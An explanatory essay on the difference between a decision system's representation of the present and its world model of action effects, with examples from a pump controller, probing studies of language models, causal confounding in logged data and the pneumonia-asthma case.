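# Representations and world models in decision systems, and why neither is automatically true

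## What a decision system encodes and what it predicts

A decision system is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions, such as a thermostat, a chess program, a robot or a human operator at a control desk. Many decision systems hold a *representation*, an internal state that encodes some feature of the domain, stands in for it, and can be wrong about it. For example, a car's navigation program stores the car's position. Many also rely on a *world model*, which is anything the system or its designers use to predict the results of an action. The navigation program uses one to estimate that the ring road will take twelve minutes.

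A navigation program stores the car's current position and estimates how long the trip would take if the driver chose a certain road. It can have the position right to the metre and the travel time badly wrong, or the reverse, and neither is true just because drivers find the program useful. People often confuse the two, partly because most well-built systems use both, and partly because AI researchers call both a "world model".

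### The vocabulary

Most of the technical terms come from the theory of Markov decision processes, which AI researchers adopted from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains the theory using the example of a robot finding its way around an office building.

The *state* is the set of facts about the environment that, together with an action, determine the probabilities of what happens next. An *action* is anything the system can do that may change the state. The *transition function*, written P(s' | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s' for each current state s and action a. If the robot stands at the lift and tries to move one junction east, the function might give a probability of 0.9 that it arrives and 0.1 that it stays put. The state must be complete enough that knowing more about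 the past would not improve the forecast. Kaelbling and colleagues call this requirement the Markov property.

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It can be as simple as a table that lists one action for each situation. An *optimiser* is a procedure that searches for the action, plan or design with the highest score. It usually needs a world model because it has to score actions that nobody has taken yet.

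The robot seldom has direct access to the state. It gets an *observation*, such as a camera image in which a corridor may look like a corner. *Hidden state* is the part of the state that a system does not observe or that its model leaves out. A system can deal with hidden state by holding a *belief*, which in this theory means only a probability for each possible state and does not imply that the system has a mind.

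A small case from the same paper shows how a belief changes. Four squares lie in a row, and the third is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three squares look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west, and a robot that runs into a wall stays where it is. At the start it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. The new belief is 0.10 for square 1, 0.45 for square 2 and 0.45 for square 4. After a second move east, again with no sign of the goal, the figures are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The rule behind these numbers is

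b'(s') ∝ P(o | s', a) × Σ P(s' | s, a) b(s)

where b is the old belief, b' the new one, o the observation, and the sum runs over all the old states s. In words: push the old belief through the transition function, then weight each result by how well it fits what the robot observed.

That formula includes the transition function, so a belief about the present depends on a model of what actions do. Suppose the robot's wheels are worn and its moves succeed only half the time. After the first move, the right belief would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. A robot that still used the 0.9 figure would consider square 1 unlikely when it was the most likely location, even if its camera worked correctly. The representation and the world model can be false separately, but an error in one can also cause an error in the other.

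### A pump, a gauge and a filter

In an invented example, a controller runs a pump that lifts water from a well through a filter. It reads the flow in litres per minute from a gauge and stores the number, which is its representation of the flow. Its world model is the rule that every extra 100 revolutions per minute (rpm) of pump speed adds 5 litres per minute of flow. When the gauge reads 50, the controller predicts that an extra 200 rpm will raise the flow to 60.

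The gauge may be working or stuck, and the filter may be clean or clogged, which gives four cases. A stuck gauge stays at 50 while the level in the well, and the flow with it, drifts up or down. The rule holds if the filter is clean, but if it is clogged, 200 extra rpm add 5 litres instead of 10.

| Case | Gauge before | True flow before | Forecast | True flow after | Gauge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
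| Gauge sound, filter clean | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Gauge stuck, filter clean | 50 | 35 | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| Gauge sound, filter clogged | 50 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Gauge stuck, filter clogged | 50 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

With a stuck gauge and a clean filter, the forecast misses by 15 litres even though the rule is true. The flow rose by 10, as the rule implies, so the whole error came from the starting figure. With a sound gauge and a clogged filter, the controller has exactly the right figure for the present flow but predicts the effect of its action incorrectly, so a more accurate gauge would not help.

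In the bottom row, the reading is 5 too low and the predicted rise is 5 too high, so the errors cancel and the forecast of 60 is correct. Someone who compared the forecast with the true flow would see no problem. But if the controller adds another 200 rpm, it will again start from 50 and forecast 60, and the flow will go to 65.

The controller also cannot distinguish the two rows with a stuck gauge, because the gauge reads 50 before and after in both. The pump delivers 45 litres in one row and 60 in the other.

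The filter's condition is hidden state, because the controller measures only the flow. A flow of 50 through a clean filter and a flow of 50 through a clogged one lead to different flows after the same action, so the flow alone is not the state in the strict sense. A better controller would estimate the probability that the filter is clogged, and raise it each time an increase in speed produced less flow than the rule implied. This works only if the gauge responds to changes in flow.

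### Craik, Dyna and the learned world model

The idea of a model that predicts events is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people think by using a "small-scale model" of external reality and of their own possible actions to try out alternatives before committing to any. According to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914*, he spent the war studying the human factor in the design of military control panels and cockpits.

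Craik broke prediction into three steps. A person translates an external process into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer does this when designing a bridge on paper, instead of building one and sending a train over it. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor does it too, using pulleys and levers to add up oscillations and give the height of the tide. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but Craik held that a model only needs to work in the same way as its original "in the aspects under consideration". He added that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. His three steps also help locate the fault. The stuck gauge is an example of a bad translation into symbols, and the clogged filter is an example of bad working from symbol to symbol.

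Richard Sutton's *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990) introduced Dyna, a family of programs that learn by trial and error while also learning a world model, which they use to generate extra, imaginary experience. His shorter account, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes tests in which a program had to find its way through a maze on a six-by-nine grid. The program had generally found the best route by its fourth trip when it took 100 imaginary steps for every real one, but it learned far more slowly when it took none.

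These programs always received their true position in the maze, so only their model could be wrong, not their representation. Sutton made the model wrong by blocking the short route after 1,000 steps and opening a longer one. Two versions of Dyna found the detour after about 800 steps, while a third, which had learned the first maze quickly, earned almost no further reward. In another test, he opened a shortcut and left the old route in place. Only the version with a built-in bonus for retrying long-neglected moves found the shortcut. The others kept collecting reward at the old rate and never encountered evidence that their model was out of date, which shows that a system can perform well with a false model as long as it avoids the part that is false.

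Dyna kept its model in a table of squares and moves. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, worked from the raw images of video games. Their system has a vision part, V, which compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, z, and a memory part, M, which predicts the next list, z', from the current one, the action a, and M's running memory, h. In symbols, M estimates P(z' | a, z, h). A small controller then chooses actions from z and h. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the paper as a revival of a design Schmidhuber published in 1990, and notes that each part has its own training target: V has to reconstruct the frame, and M has to predict the next list.

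Ha and Schmidhuber call V and M together the "world model". By the definitions above, V supplies a representation and only M is a world model. In their driving game, the controller averaged 632 points with V's code alone and 906 when it also had M's memory. That memory also contains information about the present that a single frame lacks, such as speed, so the gain does not come purely from foresight. M predicts V's next code rather than the game itself, so if V drops a detail of the scene, M can predict the codes perfectly without predicting that detail.

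### What "world model" means now

The double use of the term has continued, and the definitions of 2025 and 2026 fall on different sides of it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the narrowest definition of a world model: any approximation P̂ of the transition function whose error stays within a bound, |P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a)| ≤ ε. The paper proves that sufficiently capable agents must have one. It contrasts this definition with work that uses the phrase for representations of the environment's state alone. Taken strictly, the definition excludes any rule whose error exceeds ε, so such a rule can't be called even a bad world model. Ordinary usage, in which a world model can be false, is more convenient for discussing failures.

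Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Critiques of World Models*. In their scheme, an encoder turns sensory input into an estimate of the state, and a separate world model predicts the next state from that estimate and a proposed action. They don't count video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as world models, because these produce a fixed sequence and can't show what a different action would have led to.

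*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly, as any learned representation that captures an environment's "structure, state, or dynamics" in support of understanding, prediction or decision-making. Because of the "or", capturing the state alone is enough. A network that had learned to estimate the pump's present flow from the sound of the motor would therefore qualify even though it predicted nothing, but it would not qualify under the definition of Richens and colleagues.

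*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, tries to combine the two senses. It defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources. It distinguishes models meant for *understanding*, which compress sensory input into a stable account of the present situation, from models meant for *predicting*, which people judge by how well they simulate future states. A model may capture everything that matters for a decision but render it poorly, while a video generator may produce realistic futures but be useless for control because it fails to track hidden state or the effects of actions. The team thinks understanding should come first and prediction should serve it, and would reserve the term "world model" for systems that do both and make testable predictions.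 The team's later monograph, *Physical AI* (2026), lists representation and prediction as the two aspects of one world model.

This is reasonable advice for builders, since a robot needs both, but it works less well as terminology. If "world model" covers both the gauge reading and the rule about pump speed, an engineer who hears that the world model is wrong can't tell which of them to fix.

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from Fei-Fei Li's company, calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI and sorts the products given that name by their output. Renderers output observations, usually images. Simulators output state, and planners output actions. For the pump, a renderer would draw the gauge's dial as it would look after the speed change, a simulator would give the new flow and the filter's condition, and a planner would output "add 200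 rpm". The taxonomy is useful, but its "planner" is closer to a policy, and its "simulators" include learned models. Engineers often reserve "simulator" for a model that people have written as equations or program rules, and call one fitted to data a *learned surrogate*.

The sorting is also based on output alone. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects to this because a single internal model could produce all three kinds of output. The kind of output also doesn't determine whether it is true. A renderer can draw the dial at 60, and a simulator can report a flow of 60, when the filter is clogged and the water will come through at 55.

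## When an internal state represents something, and when it does so falsely

A stuck gauge gives the pump controller a false representation of the flow. A pebble in the pipe does not represent the flow, even though the flow moves it. A definition of representation has to explain this difference. According to *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025), cognitive scientists postulate representations to explain how a system manages to do a task.

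An internal state must meet three conditions to stand in for a feature and be capable of being wrong about it. The state must carry *information* about the feature, so that knowing the state changes the probabilities of the feature's possible values. The system must *use* the state as a stand-in, so that its behaviour depends on the state where it ought to depend on the feature. Finally, *error* must be possible, which requires some standard by which the state can be wrong.

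### Gauges and tree rings

The pump controller's stored number meets all three conditions. It normally rises and falls with the flow. The controller uses it as the flow rate when setting the pump speed. Because the engineers installed the gauge to measure flow, the number is wrong by 15 litres when the gauge sticks at 50 while 35 litres come through.

Suppose the controller also copies every reading to a log that no person or program reads. The log carries the same information, but the controller does not use it, so the log is not one of the controller's representations.

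A tree's rings carry information about its age because trees usually add one ring a year. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that a tree may fail to add one in an especially bad season, so a twelve-year-old tree may have eleven rings. The ring count is not an error, because the tree does not use it for anything. If a forester counts the rings and writes "11 years" in a notebook, though, the entry is a false representation, because the forester will rely on it in place of the tree's real age.

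### Why correlation alone leaves no room for error

A simpler account, which drops use and error and lets a state represent whatever causes it, rules out falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls this the crude causal theory and explains the problem, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Paper caused the person's mental state, so on the crude theory paper is one of the things that state represents, and the person made no mistake.

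Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem* because the state ends up representing "a cat or crumpled paper". The gauge has the same problem, since it reads 50 both when the flow is 50 and when the gauge is stuck at 50. If the reading means "the flow is 50 or the gauge is stuck", then a stuck gauge's reading is true even when 35 litres are coming through.

Restricting the theory to causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light or a working gauge, leaves two problems. The reading might mean "a flow of 50 as measured by a working gauge" rather than simply a flow of 50. And even if it does mean a flow of 50 while the gauge works, the theory still has to explain why it keeps that meaning after the gauge sticks, since otherwise the stuck reading isn't false.

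These arguments work best against theories that require a perfect correlation. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that if a state represents whatever it correlates with positively, it can be false, since a positive correlation can have exceptions. But one state correlates positively with many things, so the theory needs a further condition to determine which of them the state represents.

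Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines eight theories that try to do this using only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. According to one of the eight, a state represents the condition that makes the state most probable. Suppose the gauge shows 50 in 90 per cent of cases when the flow is 50 and in 10 per cent when it is 35. The probability of that reading given "the flow is 50 or 35" must lie between those two figures, so the reading represents "the flow is 50" and is false when the flow is 35.

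This solves the disjunction problem but creates another. The flow moves the gauge only by turning a small wheel inside it, so a reading of 50 is at least as probable given the corresponding wheel speed as given a flow of 50, and usually more probable. The theory then implies that the reading represents the wheel's speed, or nothing definite, instead of the flow. Philosophers call this the distality problem. Roche and Sober found that some of their theories could handle disjunction and others distality, but none could handle both.

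### Function as the standard

Teleological theories define correctness in terms of *function*, meaning what a thing is for. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why it counts as defective. On the usual account, a body part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them.

Fred Dretske began with *indication*. A state indicates a condition if the condition has probability one given the state and certain background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as nothing else, such as a squirrel, rings doorbells. Indication can't be false, but a state can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating. Dretske proposed that a state represents what selection or learning recruited it to indicate, which allows it to represent something falsely.

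Dretske's own example shows the difficulty. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them down towards magnetic north and so into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. This looks like a false representation of where the sediment lies, but it is just as plausible that the magnets' function is to indicate local magnetic north, in which case they worked correctly. Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. That seems to rule out errors in innate perception, and he later dropped the requirement as a condition for merely having content.

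Ruth Millikan explains what a state represents by looking at its *consumer*, the system that uses it. A frog darts its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past. This fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so on her theory the state that triggers the strike represents frog food, and it is false when the thing is a pellet. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The first call represents a leopard because monkeys survive leopards by climbing.

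Critics of Millikan object that snapping helps a frog only when the fly carries no disease and no crow is standing nearby, and that the frog is unlikely to represent all that. Paul Pietroski imagined a creature, the kimu, that climbs a hill each dawn because it likes the sight of red, which keeps it away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, its internal state represents the absence of predators, even if no living kimu has ever seen one. Millikan accepts this conclusion. Fodor thought the whole approach was hopeless and wrote that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help" (quoted in Lawrence Shapiro's *Darwin and Disjunction*).

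In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from processes other than natural selection. A system has what he calls a task function if it produces some outcome robustly and a process such as evolution or learning from feedback has stabilised that outcome. A state of the system represents a feature of the world if the relation between them explains how the system achieves the outcome. Since learning from feedback counts, a trained neural network can have representations even if no engineer planned them. The pump's gauge is an easier case, because its designers decided what it was for.

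### Representing as a map does

A map represents an area by preserving the spatial relations between its places. If one village lies between two others on the map, it also lies between them on the ground. Philosophers call an internal state that represents things this way a *structural representation*. A standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region in which particular cells fire when the rat is in particular places, and the strength of the connections between cells corresponds to the distances between those places.

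Defenders of structural representation require more than a matching pattern. The structure must guide action, and the animal must be able to use it when what it represents is not present, as when it plans a route. The system should also be able to detect a mismatch between the structure and what it represents. A structural representation can be false in one part and true elsewhere. If a controller for several wells stores a plan of the pipes with two valves swapped, it will close the wrong valve when it needs to shut off either of them, but it will handle the rest of the network correctly.

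An old objection to explaining representation by resemblance is that resemblance is symmetric, while representation usually isn't. A village resembles its map as much as the map resembles it, but the village doesn't represent the map. Similarly, a photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, though it is a photograph of only one of them. Resemblance is also easy to find, because with enough freedom to choose which relations count, almost any collection of things matches any other of the same size. The usual reply is that only the resemblance that the system exploits matters. This seems right, but it means that the system's use of the resemblance explains much of what resemblance itself was supposed to explain.

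The philosopher William Ramsey is stricter about states that work like detectors. In his view, the cells in a frog's brain that respond to bugs are only a causal link between a bug and a tongue movement, and calling them representations adds nothing.

### Is content only the observer's gloss?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that ascribing representations to a brain is a conceptual mistake, because only whole people and animals represent things. A common reply is that scientists often extend words to new cases, as physiologists did when they described the heart as a pump. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had the more practical objection that he thought robots could do without representations.

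A subtler objection accepts that internal states guide behaviour but holds that their content is only an observer's interpretation. The controller's circuits respond to a voltage, so we can explain every change in pump speed by fully describing the voltage, without mentioning flow. Frances Egan raised two objections of this kind to Shea's theory, arguing that it contains a pragmatic element he had not recognised and that it leaves content with nothing to explain.

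In Shea's theory, content explains success and failure. Suppose the controller receives the same voltage on Monday and Tuesday, corresponding to a reading of 50, and adds 200 rpm both times. On Monday the pump then delivers the 60 litres it should. On Tuesday the gauge is stuck, and the pump delivers 45. The voltage was the same on both days, so it can't explain the difference. The difference arose because the voltage matched the flow on Monday but not on Tuesday. A wider physical account that included the water would also explain this, but only by including that match, which is what makes the reading true or false.

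The objection about a pragmatic element is harder to answer, because observers may have some choice about which outcome to treat as the system's task. Definitions of representation also vary. For example, philosophers disagree about whether the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things keep themselves in viable states, involves representations, even though its computational models are fully open to inspection. In *Modelling ourselves*, Pezzulo and Sims (2021) trace this disagreement to different assumptions about which aspects matter: how the system is organised, structural similarity, content or functional role.

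### What a probe shows

A neural network's internal state is a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which it computes afresh for each input. Nobody assigns them meanings in advance. To find out whether they encode some feature, researchers train a *probe*, a small predictor that takes the activations as its input. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

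ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and ŷ the predicted value of the feature. The researchers train the probe by adjusting w and b to bring ŷ close to the known values, then test it on examples they held back.

A good score on those examples shows that the activations carry information about the feature in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the network uses that information. *Representation with a capital 'R'* also distinguishes basic encoding from functional use, and argues that current methods in neuroscience and AI often concentrate on encoding.

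A probe's score can mislead, because the probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language network. They also trained probes on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly given one of the 45 tags and kept it wherever it occurred. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which word had which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the scores on the real task and the control task *selectivity*.

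| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe also reached 96.3 per cent on a network whose context-processing layers were untrained.

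Tiago Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that control tasks don't look like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real tags, even though other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information a control task requires. The random tags depend only on which word is present, and a network may well encode that. Selectivity remains a standard check in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, but treating it as a warning about powerful probes is safer than treating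 it as a measure of what a network represents.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is a well-known probing study, now mainly of historical interest, of Llama-2, a family of language models from that year. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of almost 40,000 places around the world through the models, recorded the activations and trained linear probes on them to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures, works of art and headlines.

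They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for world places and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for places in New York.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe might score well even if the model held no map. The model might encode only which country each place is in, and the probe could learn where each country lies from its training labels. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and then tested them on places in that country. Their error measure is the share of places whose predicted positions are nearer to the true location than the prediction for the right place, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164.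 The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features of its own. When they left out boroughs of New York, the error was 0.433, not much better than chance.

The names also contain clues. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates from spelling alone, using counts of short letter sequences, and reached an R² of 0.61 for world places. Garg calls such a baseline a *floor* and measures how much of the gap between it and a perfect score the probe closes. For the largest model, that fraction is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.77, so most of what spelling leaves unexplained can still be decoded from the activations. For New York, spelling alone scores 0.33, while the published probes score 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest.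 These scores therefore can't show whether the activations encode a map of the city or just borough names and numbers in the text.

### Changing the state to test for use

Researchers can test whether a system uses a state by changing that state and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. Suppose the pump controller has a target of 60 litres and a stored flow of 50, so it will add 200 rpm. If an engineer overwrites the 50 with 40, it should add 400. Overwriting the unused log will change nothing, although a probe could recover the flow equally well from the log or the stored value. The size of the change matters too, because damaging almost any part of a controller will alter its behaviour somehow.

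Gurnee and Tegmark tried this on a small scale. In the smallest model, they found a neuron whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of works of art and entertainment. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". When they held the neuron at different values, the model predicted different decades. This is much better evidence than a probe score that the model uses the information, but it covers only one neuron and a few examples.

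They also switched off a "space neuron" and found that the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most were all about climate or temperature. Several required the code for a tropical climate. So the model uses the neuron, but perhaps for warmth rather than location. Latitude and warmth usually go together, which makes this a practical case of the disjunction problem. Experiments with cool places near the equator, such as Quito, could help separate the two.

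### How a network's representation comes to be false

A state can meet all three conditions and still be false. For example, a network might estimate the pump's flow from the sound of the motor and pass its estimate to the controller. If the microphone breaks, the network may process the recording correctly and still produce a false estimate. This is the same kind of error as the stuck gauge, and the remedy is to replace the microphone.

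The network can also learn errors from its training data. If the technicians took the flow figures from a gauge stuck at 50, the network will learn to associate the sound of a 35-litre flow with 50. A language model can likewise learn the wrong location for a town from texts that repeat the mistake. A probe won't reveal the error if its labels come from the same source, because its score measures agreement with those labels.

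A feature may instead track a *proxy*, something that accompanied the intended feature in training but may not accompany it elsewhere. Garg re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to tell whether a statement is true. One of them, trained on statements that one number is larger than another, was right only 7 per cent of the time on statements that one number is smaller, so it would have done far better with its answers reversed. A probe would fail in this way if it detected whether the first number was larger rather than whether the statement was true. Probes trained on both kinds of statement were right 97 per cent of the time on an unrelated set of Spanish–English translations, where a classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance.

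The pump's network could make a similar mistake by tracking motor speed, which correlates with flow as long as the filter is clean. When the filter clogs, the estimate stays high while the flow drops. On Millikan's theory the estimate is false, because relying on it helped in training only when it matched the flow. Someone who thinks the state merely has the function of indicating motor speed would call it true and attribute the error to the controller, which uses it as a measure of flow. On either view, the remedy is to train the network on recordings made with clogged filters, so that motor speed predicts flow less well.

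## When a prediction amounts to a world model

A network that forecasts the next hour's flow from the sound of the pump's motor may still be no help in choosing a pump speed, because it may not predict how changing the speed would change the flow. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle up does not improve the weather.

A world model makes a more specific kind of prediction, about what will happen if the system takes a given action. It has to cover actions the system would not normally take, because choosing means comparing the usual action with the alternatives.

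### Seeing a speed and setting a speed

An *observational* prediction, P(next | action), is the probability of a next state given that someone has seen the action occur. An *interventional* prediction, P(next | do(action)), is the probability of that state given that someone makes the action occur. A state can be more likely than usual when the action is observed, yet less likely than usual when someone makes the action occur.

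Suppose that before the pump had a controller, operators set its speed by hand on a dial from 0 to 100 and logged the speed and the water pressure. When the town's demand for water was low, they ran the pump at 40, and the pressure was 5 bar. When demand was high, they ran it at 80, but the pressure was only 4 bar because so many taps were open. At any fixed demand, raising the speed by one unit raises the pressure by 0.05 bar.

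An engineer who fits a line to the logs will find that pressure is 1 bar lower when speed is 40 units higher. But raising the speed from 40 to 80 at a fixed demand adds 40 × 0.05 = 2 bar.

| | Speed 40 | Speed 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand | 5 bar (in the logs) | 7 bar |
| High demand | 2 bar | 4 bar (in the logs) |

A controller that used the engineer's line to raise the pressure when demand was high would turn the pump down to 40. The line predicts 5 bar at that setting, but the actual pressure would be 2 bar.

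Demand is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome. With z for demand, a for speed and o for pressure, the two kinds of prediction are

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | z, a) P(z | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | z, a) P(z)

where each sum runs over the levels of demand. The formulas differ only in how much weight they give each level. Seeing the dial at 80 makes it certain that demand is high, so the observational prediction is 4 bar. Turning the dial to 80 does nothing to demand. If demand is high half the time, the average pressure after setting the dial to 80 is (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5 bar, and after setting it to 40 it is (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 bar. The difference is the correct 2 bar.

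The line from the logs is still true as an observational prediction. A visitor who can see the dial but not the pressure gauge should guess 4 bar when the dial is at 80. The line is false only as a prediction of what turning the dial will do.

Recording demand in the logs would expose the confusion but would not fill in the table. The operators never ran the pump at 80 when demand was low or at 40 when it was high, so the logs are equally consistent with pressure rising by 0.05 bar per unit of speed, staying the same, or falling. The engineer would have to try an unusual speed for a few minutes or work out the effect from the pump's design.

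Longer logs do not help either. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives an example with two actions and a hidden condition. The entries here are the probabilities of success.

| | Condition absent (1/3 of cases) | Condition present (2/3 of cases) | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
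| Action B | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5/18 |

Action A is better in both columns. But suppose the logs come from someone who could see the condition and took A when it was absent and B when it was present. In those logs A succeeds a quarter of the time and B a third of the time, so B looks better, and more logs of the same kind wouldn't change that. A doctor who bases treatment on a patient's appearance without recording that appearance could produce records like this.

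The hidden condition causes this bias only because the person who made the decisions knew about it. If that person had not known either, A and B would have succeeded in 5/12 and 5/18 of the logged cases, which are the right figures. Linial and colleagues therefore distinguish confounding from partial observability, which means only that a system cannot observe part of the state.

Definitions of a world model vary in how much they require. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that predicts how the relevant parts of a scene will change, whether or not it takes a proposed action as input. The paper calls a model *controllable* if it also predicts how different actions change the result and those predicted differences match real transitions held out from training. Wang, Cheng and colleagues warn that conditioning on recorded actions does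 not isolate an action's effect.

"Controllable" combines two questions that should be kept separate: whether a model makes predictions about actions, and whether those predictions are right. The engineer's line becomes a world model once a controller uses it to choose speeds, even though it is false.

Zhu treats a policy and a model of what actions do as two conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and observations. This works if the history the model conditions on includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. It would also work if the pump's operators had set the dial at random, but with the logs they actually kept, it produces a model in which raising the speed lowers the pressure.

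### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

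A third method produced rules that people could read, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

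The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk, and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix this problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns nobody had noticed, for example about pregnant women. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

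Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. Their model added up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features, so people could inspect each one. It slightly outperformed the other methods they compared on this dataset and learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

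The pneumonia model's fault differs slightly from the one in the pump's logs, which recorded the action. The model has no input for the care a patient receives, so it predicts the risk of death under the care that hospitals usually gave, but the hospital needs to know the risk if it sends the patient home.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the usual care too. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the asthma pattern improves the model's test score. He considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions, which is reasonable because insurers want to know how patients will fare under existing care. The suggested repair is to set the asthma term to zero or have an expert redraw it. This removes a dangerous prediction, but the corrected figure is an expert's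 estimate, because the records contain few asthmatics whom doctors sent home.

### When a system takes its own choices as evidence

A system that imitates people can make a related mistake about itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize, so P(prize | box opened) = 1.

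Now the model has to choose a box without any information about where the prize is. It picks one at random, because the expert's choices were evenly split. If it then conditions on its own pick as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize. The correct probability is P(prize | do(open box)) = 1/2.

The model is wrong about where the prize is, so its representation of the present is false. Its world model can still be true, because it may be right about what opening a box does. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion and treat it as a separate problem from confounding in logged data.

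The error can persist even when the results contradict it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert pulled the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model begins with a probability of 0.20 that arm 3 is the best, pulls it and wins nothing. That probability should fall to about 0.08, but it rises to 0.33 if the model also counts its own pull as expert advice.

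Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on the wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run.

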